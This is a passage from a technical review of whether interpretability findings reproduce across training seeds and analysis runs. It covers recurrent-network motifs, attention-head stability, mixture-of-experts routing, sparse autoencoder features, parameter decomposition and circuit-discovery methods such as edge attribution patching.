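Researchers call a recurring pattern of this kind, such as a line attractor, a dynamical motif. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argue that a network trained on several tasks reuses the same motif wherever possible. In the terms used here, one part of the network handles a subtask that several tasks share, unlike in Csordás and colleagues' networks, which learned addition twice.

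Reuse within a network doesn't imply that different training seeds produce the same motifs. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) provide better evidence on that question in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 40 networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, on one of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks, in which a network receives an angle, stores it through a delay, and then outputs it. All 40 used the solution that earlier studies had described, a ring of fixed points with a position for each angle. The ring doesn't affect the output during the delay, but it rotates so that it does when the network has to respond.

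### Tasks with several solutions

Other tasks do produce different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a wide variety of solutions to each task it examined and sorted them into a handful of types. Some differences appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training. In a two-neuron network, the study traced the type of solution to the initial connections.

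A network can also have both stable and unstable parts. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to produce several brain-like rhythms and switch between them. The group of neurons behind one rhythm, theta, stayed largely separate from the others in every run. How the other three rhythms shared neurons depended on the initial weights, and so did the switching mechanism. Some networks switched by changing the strength of their oscillations and others by changing how the oscillations interfered. A single stability score for the whole network would average the stable and unstable parts together.

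In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes variation between runs larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 starting points for each condition, and compared them at three levels.

- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after the best rotation.
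- For weights, they measured the distance between the recurrent weight matrices after reordering the neurons to match as well as possible.
- For behaviour, they made the trials longer than in training, usually twice as long, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

| As this increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
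| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The penalties favoured weight matrices with many zeros or a few dominant patterns.

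Ann Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs. In a task that compares two pulses separated by a delay, they also lengthened the delay or asked for the size of the difference as well as its sign. Requiring the size led the networks to form additional line attractors, and their dynamics became more alike. Fewer dynamics can solve a harder task, but training on it also moves the weights further from their random starting values, which may be why the final weights differ more between networks. As tasks get harder, an analyst would therefore find more stability in the networks' dynamics and less in their weights.

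Ann Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant to isolate the effect of network size. Making a network wider ordinarily weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike across runs, so their result doesn't mean that larger networks trained in the usual way will have more similar dynamics.

Similar dynamics don't guarantee similar behaviour either. With stronger feature learning, networks had more similar dynamics but behaved less alike on longer trials, possibly because they had fitted the training data too closely. The scores are averages over pairs of networks, so they don't show whether the networks vary gradually or fall into separate types.

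### Solutions that ordinary training misses

If every seed gives the same solution, the task may allow only one, or training may favour one of several. Qian and Pehlevan tested this by training networks to be different. They began with an ordinary network as a reference, then trained a second one to minimise

task error + λS

where S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third network had to differ from both of the others. Before calculating S, they removed the part of the activity that directly drives the output, because two networks that solve the task must have that part in common.

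S measures how well the new network predicts the reference. If it measured the reverse, the new network could contain a copy of the old solution and still appear different, because large amounts of irrelevant activity would mask the copy. In the direction S uses, the copy would still predict the reference well despite that activity.

On each of three tasks, the ordinary networks all found the usual solution, but the penalised ones found others. In the cued task, they kept track of the total through oscillating activity instead of line attractors. In the three-input memory task, one penalised network had no stable fixed points for any of the eight memories. Another had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, but none was stable. In the angle task, the first penalised network held the angle in a pattern that kept rotating during the delay, so the direction that encoded the angle kept changing.

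These networks succeeded and failed under different conditions from the ordinary ones, which shows that they had learned different solutions. The ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions, and the penalised networks' outputs in the memory task had small but visible flaws. But the rotating solution did significantly better than the ordinary ones when the angle task combined heavy noise with a long delay, and significantly worse when the delay was short. In the cued task, the third network performed moderately better under heavy noise.

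So Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks reached similar solutions at least partly because training favours simple dynamics. This preference is not arbitrary, since the usual solutions also tended to work better in training conditions. The experiment had only two penalised networks per task, so it shows that other solutions exist but not how many. It also covers only tasks whose usual solution relies on fixed points. The results are consistent with the finding that networks trained in the ordinary way use a ring of fixed points to remember an angle, but they show that the task does not require one.

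That stronger claim matters in neuroscience, where researchers use trained networks to suggest how a brain might do the same task. Qian and Pehlevan cite Pagan and colleagues (2025), who trained many networks on a task in which context determines which evidence counts. The networks' solutions fell in only one corner of the range compatible with the neural recordings.

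## Do larger models keep the same components when retrained?

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers are designed with distinct parts, which include attention heads and, in some models, experts. If these parts learned the same roles each time a model was retrained, an analyst who described a circuit in one copy could expect to find it in the next. Testing this requires training a model many times, so most of the evidence comes from language models with 3 million to 410 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

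### Scoring attention heads

For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. The weights set how much information the head copies from each token. For a text of n tokens, they form an n by n table. Bali and colleagues compare heads through these tables because the rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every copy of a model, while the axes of its layers don't correspond from one copy to another.

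They trained 26 designs of GPT-style model. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, training with Adam or AdamW, and the presence or absence of the feedforward blocks that normally follow attention. The other two are 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, one trained with each algorithm. They used 50 seeds for each smaller design and five for each GPT-2 small, for a total of 1,210 networks.

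A head's stability score takes four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to the head and to a candidate head in another copy, and calculate the cosine similarity of their two tables.
2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the other copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other copies.

Two heads may share a match, since the method doesn't pair them one-to-one.

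In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores slightly, but the dip remained. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, although middle-layer heads more often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

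### How low is 0.70?

Attention weights are never negative, so even heads with nothing in common have a positive cosine. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token, and another spreads its weight evenly over everything so far. On a text of n tokens, the cosine between their tables is

√( (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n )

This score is 0.68 for a prompt of 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues asked for main prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, for which these two heads would score between 0.47 and 0.25. A layer average of 0.70 is well above that range, but it isn't 70 percent of the way from no agreement to full agreement.

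They also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which they attribute to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. But different heads look more alike on short prompts, so by the same arithmetic, some of the fall would occur even if retraining changed the heads by the same amount at every prompt length.

A better baseline is the similarity between heads in the same layer of one network, which Bali and colleagues also measured. Heads in the early and late layers tended to resemble other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers were the most distinctive. When the heads in a layer are alike, each one can match many heads in another copy of the network. High scores in the first layer therefore show that every copy has a layer of similar heads there, but not that each individual head comes back.

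### The effect of AdamW

Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights, which determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In a two-layer model it is always 1 or −1, because there are only two points.) They suspected that growing weights made the heads less stable, so they tried AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

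AdamW made attention heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the designs without feedforward blocks, but the gain was small in 2- and 4-layer models with those blocks. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers, and the models predicted held-out text about as well as they did without it. Bali and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but they show it in charts and don't give its size as a number.

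If different seeds do arrive at the same heads more often under AdamW, using it would be an easy way to make circuits more reproducible. But smaller query weights could also explain the result, because they generally make a head's attention more even, and two heads that both attend evenly have similar tables whatever else they do. Comparing each head's score with its similarity to other heads in its own network, under both training algorithms, would help distinguish the two explanations.

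### Do the unstable heads matter more?

Bali and colleagues deleted the heads of one network one at a time and measured how much worse the network predicted text. Within each layer, they then correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, so in the later layers the less stable heads mattered somewhat more.

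It would be a problem for circuit research if the heads most worth explaining were the least likely to reappear after retraining, but there is little evidence that they are. With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

They also compared the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and found it consistently more stable than the heads. AdamW made little difference to the residual stream's stability. However, they scored the residual stream with a form of CKA, which ignores rotations, and the heads with a cosine between tables. The result fits the idea that different sets of heads build up similar information, but CKA is the more forgiving measure, which may explain some of the gap.

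### What an attention pattern leaves out

An attention table records where a head looks but not what it copies. The head's output at position i is

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, xⱼ is the information stored at j, and W is a matrix that selects and transforms part of it. Two heads with identical tables but different W could copy different things from the same word, such as whether it is plural and what it means. Bali and colleagues' score would be a perfect 1.

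The score can also miss real matches. An earlier layer may have copied information about a sentence's subject to a later word, so two heads that do the same job could read it from different places, one from the subject and the other from the later word. One copy of a model might also split a job between two heads when another copy uses only one. To detect such cases, a researcher would have to compare what the heads write into the residual stream, or what happens when each is removed. The deletion experiment measured how much each head mattered, but not whether two matched heads did the same job.

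### When heads appear, and where

Retrained models may match in some ways but not in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to similar parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

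Trott examined the depth and timing of "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in the Pythia language models. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved throughout training. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each. Trott scored each head by the average weight it gave to the previous token in a collection of stories.

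The highest score in each network rose steeply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. It rose slightly earlier, faster and further in larger models. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and position varied even more between models of different sizes.

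Learning curves from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from models of different sizes averaged 0.95. The timing does agree closely, but these correlations overstate the agreement because any two curves that start flat, climb once and level off will be highly correlated. Each curve also follows whichever head scores highest at that moment, so it can look smooth even if one head takes over from another. Trott identified the heads only by their attention patterns and didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

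### Four copies of one small model

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared four copies of a two-layer model with eight attention heads in each layer and found the same three types of head in every copy. Current-token heads attend to the current token, previous-token heads attend to the one before it, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Every copy had one current-token head. Two copies had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each.

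Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same four copies and concluded that they share a "body plan" but use different heads to carry it out. Much of that difference is only in how the heads are numbered, and the real difference is in how many heads share a job. For example, the induction head is number 0 in the second layer of one copy and number 6 in another, but heads within a layer have no natural order. The induction head's layer couldn't vary much, because an induction circuit needs its previous-token head in an earlier layer and the model has only two layers.

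To compare the overall organisation, Wang and colleagues calculated a number called a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is over small random changes to the head's weights. φ is the resulting rise in the model's average error, ℓ is the model's error on this token, and L is its average error. A negative χ means changes that raise the average error tend to raise the error on this token even more, which suggests the head helps predict the token. A positive χ suggests the head hinders that prediction.

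Each token therefore has 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted about 260,000 tokens so that those with similar numbers lay close together. The plots for all four copies had a similar shape. Word endings lay along one side and repeated sequences along the other, and tokens from long runs of spaces formed a separate "fin". However, the fin developed differently across the copies, with its tokens initially breaking away from the rest in only two of them.

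This suggests that the copies share an organisation, but the comparison was mostly by eye. In the copy studied most closely, 95 percent of the variation lay along one direction, which roughly follows a token's average susceptibility over all heads. An average doesn't show what each head does, so networks whose heads have different roles could still produce plots of similar shape. The next direction, with under 3 percent of the variation, is more informative. It separates the heads of the induction circuit from the others, and the same pattern appears in all four copies.

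### Circuits that persist as their parts change

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but did not test different seeds. Each snapshot of a training run develops from the weights of the one before, and models of different sizes have different designs. A circuit could therefore persist across snapshots and model sizes and still change with a new seed.

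Their most detailed example was a task in which the model must name the right person. After "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", it should say "Anna". In the circuit they found, some heads detect the name that has appeared twice. Other heads use this to steer attention away from that name, and "name-mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Another group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

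Some heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Another head, which had continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that ability late in training as a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed steady through such changes.

To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step depended on the expected heads. They blocked the effect of those heads on the step and divided the resulting damage by the damage from blocking every head that could influence the step. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed and were also high in larger models. Unlike the 160-million-parameter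 model, the larger models used heads dedicated to detecting duplicate names.

So the steps of an algorithm can stay the same even when different heads carry them out. But Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from one fully trained model and then looked for it elsewhere, and a share of 50 percent leaves room for other mechanisms that this test would not identify. They also caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

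Other evidence suggests that circuits can become less uniform as training continues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) built separate circuits for individual inputs to the same task in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The circuits had the most in common during the first 32 billion tokens of training, and less afterward. The method used to find circuits also affects how much they have in common.

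### Experts and near-ties

A mixture-of-experts model, like the modular networks of Kirsch and colleagues, explicitly divides computation among modules. These modules, called experts, are small feedforward blocks, and a router sends each token to the k experts it scores highest. An analyst can therefore see directly which experts processed each token.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, found that these assignments are extremely sensitive to the details of training. Developers usually spread training over many machines, and the layout can change when they resume a job on different hardware. A new layout changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round their results, this can change the totals very slightly.

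Xin trained 80 small language models. The baseline model had 25 million parameters and 16 experts per layer, four of which processed each token. Most runs changed one thing and kept the same training seed. Xin compared the models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. The table shows the divergence as a fraction of the divergence that a new seed causes.

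| What changed | Difference in predictions (new seed = 1) | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.80 | 92% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.81 | 93% |
| Number of processor threads | 0.79 | 92% |
| Order of the training data | 1.46 | 96% |
| Layout, for a model without experts | 0.12 | – |

The models performed about equally well, with final error between 4.58 and 4.61 across the nine layouts and between 4.58 and 4.63 across the four new seeds.

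The divergence begins with near-ties in the router. If the fourth- and fifth-ranked experts for a token have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them. A different expert then learns from that token, which slightly changes later scores and causes more swaps. At step 16, the typical gap between the two scores was several hundred times smaller in decisions that had flipped than in those that hadn't. From step 128 on, decisions with large gaps also flipped, because the weights had diverged.

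The model without experts has no such tipping points, so small errors stayed small when it used 32-bit numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers, its difference rose from 0.12 to 0.58, while the mixture-of-experts model stayed at about 0.8. Changing the layout 10 percent of the way through training made about 35 percent as much difference as a new seed, while changing it 84 percent of the way through made only about 2 percent as much.

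Reusing a training seed isn't enough to reproduce one of these models. If an analyst retrains one on different hardware to check a claim about expert 7, expert 7 in the new model may not match the original. Xin's models were very small and trained on only 20 million tokens, so the exact percentages may not hold for commercial models.

The 92 percent figure also exaggerates the difference, because a decision counts as different if even one of the four experts changes. Two random choices of four experts out of 16 would match once in 1,820 times, so 8 percent agreement is far above chance. The measure also gets stricter as the number of experts grows. With 64 experts, 16 of them active, essentially every decision differed, but the predictions were no further apart than with eight experts. Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable.

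Xin also did not match experts between runs. All the layouts started from the same weights, so Xin compared expert 7 in one run with expert 7 in another. If two experts had traded roles during training, every token they handled could count as a difference. Such trades probably don't explain most of the 92 percent. When Xin interpolated linearly between the weights of two networks, error rose by 0.42 for a change of layout and by 3.5 for a new seed, which suggests that the layout runs still had much of their structure in the same places.

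### Specialisation that returns after matching

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) did match experts in *PRISM* and found a more stable division. They trained an image network to imitate three larger ones in turn: CLIP, which is strong on the meaning of images; DINOv2, which captures fine local detail; and SAM, which is good at outlines. Four of the network's layers had 15 experts each, and the router chose three for each image patch.

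Different teachers came to use different experts. Across three pairs of teachers and four layers, the two teachers shared no active experts in seven of the twelve combinations. Tang and colleagues then retrained the network with new seeds and matched the experts one-to-one across runs. The same pattern of specialisation returned each time, sharp in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one.

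The router was told which teacher the network was imitating, which strongly pushed the networks towards this division. The researchers also chose the categories, as with the masks for named subtasks. Matching also makes agreement easy to find, because if five experts serve each teacher in every network, the three groups can line up perfectly whatever the individual experts have learned. Tang and colleagues show the matched patterns as heatmaps without a score or a chance baseline.

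Comparing what experts represent might not show whether retraining produces the same ones. *Beyond Routing* (2026) found that experts within one image network represented the similarities between images in much the same way, even though different images activated them most strongly. By that measure, nearly any expert would have a good match in another network.

The results of Xin and of Tang and colleagues are compatible, because Xin's concern individual tokens while Tang's concern averages over a whole category of inputs. An expert could keep serving mainly CLIP even if it receives different image patches in each run. The router in PRISM also has a clear signal separating the teachers, so a near-tie is more likely between two experts for the same teacher than between experts for different teachers. Xin's language models had no such signal, and it is unclear whether their experts would show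 similar specialities across runs if they were matched.

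## How much do analysis methods vary on a single fixed network?

When researchers repeat an analysis on one trained network, any disagreement between the results comes from the analysis. The repeated mask searches described earlier agreed closely in some cases and poorly in others. Researchers studying language models more often look for features, components of the weights, or circuits, and their results also vary widely.

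### Two dictionaries for one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its feature strengths z, and from them its approximation ĥ of the activations h, as follows:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_dec is the dictionary of features, written earlier as D. In the standard version, σ replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and α sets how strongly it does so. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. Neither version requires the features to be ones the network uses. The loss also has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to this.

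Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only about 30 percent of their features. On a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35 percent of the features in one dictionary were missing from all eight others. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight, so some features must recur far more reliably than others. By the eighth comparison, the missing share was falling slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

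Some features that appear in only one run are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but some found in only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it from another run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

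### Smaller dictionaries agree more

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and more overlap when the SAEs trained for longer. The low figure for Llama can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, because the model changed too. Karl Li compared dictionary sizes on a single layer of the image model DINOv2. With 6,144 features, 41 percent of matched pairs passed his removal test, and halving the dictionary raised this to 70 percent.

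Very small dictionaries can be even more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of just 15 features to sort a language model's reasoning steps into types, which might include checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence before training the SAE, then repeated the training with five seeds. On average, 93.3 percent of features (14 out of 15) matched between runs, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

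Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the 30 percent found in Llama, and attribute the difference to their small dictionary and sentence-level approach. Both probably matter. Averaging over a sentence removes much of the detail about individual words, and 15 features can capture only the main ways sentences differ. With so few features, training can reach fewer good solutions. The resulting description is also much coarser, and it could be the same in every run and still leave out most of what the model computes.

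### How often does each feature return?

The percentage of features that two runs share doesn't show which features are reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* scored each feature separately. A feature's stability score is the share of 95 other TopK dictionaries for the same GPT-2 layer that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature. Features scoring at least 0.95 count as stable, and those scoring at most 0.05 count as unstable.

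The average score was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. These results look better than the 30 and 42 percent in the earlier experiments, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test was easier to pass because it compared only directions, not the weights that determine when a feature is active.

The same study also compared types of SAE on this layer, all with 16,384 features:

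| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The standard SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but reduced stability.

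Standard SAEs aren't stable everywhere. When Choi and colleagues trained three of them on the image model CLIP, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.525, which partly motivates the more stable methods discussed later. Longer training doesn't remove this instability. In the main TopK setting on GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

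### What do the unstable features contribute?

If unstable features carried much of the information in a layer, any single dictionary would be a poor guide to that layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested whether they do by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active on about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the study removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage than removing the stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the network's original activations.

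Unstable and stable features also respond to different things. Automatically written explanations described many unstable features in terms of spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones.

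So the features most likely to disappear in another run tend to matter less, at least for ordinary web text. This is only true on average, and one of these features could still matter a great deal for a rare behaviour, so the result is less reassuring for an analyst looking for such a feature.

### A shared region without shared features

SAEs from different runs seem to put their unstable features in roughly the same region of the activations but divide that region differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary, and it worked about as well on other dictionaries. The directions that best summarised the unstable features of one run also summarised those of other runs well.

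The study's synthetic experiment shows how this could happen. It confined 20 of its 100 known features to a single plane, where an SAE could mix or rotate them with little effect on the reconstruction, and those were the features SAEs failed to recover reliably. The study presents this as one cause of instability, not as an explanation for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

If runs differed only in how they divided a shared region, a combination of features from one SAE should be able to replace a feature missing from another. Karl Li tested this on his image models. For each feature, he built one replacement from up to eight of the second SAE's features and another from a weighted sum of all of them. He then removed the original and each replacement in turn and compared the effects.

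The weighted sums helped very little. In the setting where matching worked best, 1,790 of 2,560 single matches passed his test, and the weighted sums raised the total only to 1,852. In each of his three main settings, between 544 and 2,048 features had no close match, and at most 11 of those passed. One likely reason is that SAE features switch on and off. Features in the second SAE may cover the right region but respond to different parts of an image, and fixed weights can't correct for that.

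Karl Li used standard SAEs on image models, so his results don't contradict the findings about GPT-2. But they show that finding the same region in two runs isn't enough to make the features interchangeable. Even fewer features matched when he required agreement across all his seeds. Between 8 and 58 percent, depending on the setting, had a match that passed in all four other SAEs.

### Dividing the weights

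Parameter decomposition might seem less open to chance, because its components have to add up to the network's actual weights. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ, as before, plus a small remainder.
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale g from 0 to 1.
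3. The method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights:

   W′ = Σ m uvᵀ

A piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while a piece with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the altered network's predictions close to the original's with as few important pieces as possible.

The method tests whether the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination by drawing some values of m at random and choosing others to do as much damage as possible.

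The researchers applied this decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. The researchers then repeated the decomposition with different seeds.

For comparison, they did the same with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. A per-layer transcoder replaces one feedforward layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to several later layers. Every score below is a mean max cosine similarity, so several objects may be matched to the same one.

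| What was compared | Agreement between seeds | Agreement before training |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors u | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input vectors v | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole pieces uvᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Components built from several pieces | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, local training | 0.81 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local training | 0.61 | – |
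| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.35 | – |

The average score for whole pieces, 0.28, is low partly because the cosines for u and v are multiplied, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. It is still far above the 0.01 that the pieces scored before training, so the runs found related structure. But the average doesn't show whether a minority of pieces match almost exactly and the rest are unrelated, or whether all of them match weakly.

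### Why the training objective matters so much

The same kind of per-layer transcoder scored 0.81 with local training and 0.44 with end-to-end training. Local training requires the transcoder to match the layer's own output, which in this model is 768 numbers per token, while end-to-end training requires only that the model's final predictions be right. Many different intermediate activations lead to nearly the same predictions, so different seeds can more easily arrive at different features.

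End-to-end training also allows transcoders in different layers to adapt to one another. In one experiment, the researchers replaced all four feedforward layers and trained each transcoder on activations that already contained the errors of the earlier ones. With the same kind of input, the best set raised the model's prediction error by only 0.32, but with clean activations from the original model, the error rose by 1.6 to 2.2. They conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors from earlier layers. Transcoders trained from two different seeds could easily make different errors and learn different corrections.

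This explanation fits the transcoders better than it fits parameter decomposition, which also trains end to end. Parameter decomposition performed similarly with clean and altered activations. It also reproduced the model's intermediate activations fairly well without being trained to, with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when the researchers added that goal. Yet its u and v vectors agreed between seeds only slightly better than the features of end-to-end transcoders did. Some of its instability probably has another cause, perhaps the freedom to write one matrix as a sum of more pieces than it has rows or columns. Comparing seeds of the version trained to match intermediate activations would help settle this.

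### Finding circuits by edge attribution patching

Circuit discovery doesn't need to start from random weights, so some methods return exactly the same circuit when rerun with the same data and settings. Their results vary when the analyst changes the data or the settings.

Edge attribution patching begins with pairs of inputs. In the name-prediction task described earlier, x might be a sentence in which Tom passes the salt to Anna, and x′ an altered version in which the right answer is different. Let Y measure how strongly the model prefers the correct name. The importance of an edge is the change in Y when that edge alone carries the activation it would have on x′:

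S = Y(x, edge set to a′) − Y(x)

Here a′ is the edge's activation on x′, and a is its activation on x. Computing S exactly takes about two runs of the network per edge, or roughly 65,000 runs for every input to GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching avoids this by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of Y:

S ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

A few runs are then enough to score every edge. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between x and x′, because the gradient at one point can be misleading. With either method, the analyst averages the scores and applies a selection rule as before.

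Méloux and colleagues found variation at each stage. Even when they computed an edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. When they used the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean, enough to move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. Because every edge is either in or out, small changes in the scores can produce large changes in the circuit.

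### New samples and new settings

Méloux and colleagues repeated a circuit search under different conditions on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 when they resampled the original inputs with replacement, 0.79 when they used new sets of inputs, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

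Surprisingly, resampling did more harm than new inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges are sensitive to sampling noise but that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a new set of inputs also brings sampling noise, so this can't be the whole explanation. The averages also don't cover the same set of tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

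Changing the settings could replace almost the entire circuit. In one task, the model has to complete a date with a year later than one mentioned in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges on this task, with only three edges in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.086). The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of inputs, so their performance gave little reason to prefer either.

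On the name-prediction task, two of the circuits shared only one edge. But all seven circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs, so they are weak evidence about how much good explanations would vary. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits' overlaps with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.53 to 1.

The choice of altered input x′ also matters. When Méloux and colleagues made the altered inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2's word embeddings, the circuit changed with the strength of the noise. A circuit found this way is therefore specific to the disturbance used.

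### Components that appear in every circuit

High agreement between circuits can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied six tasks in five language models, using EAP-IG and a related method called relevance patching. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, the study took the top 10 percent of the model's parts as that input's circuit. It defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

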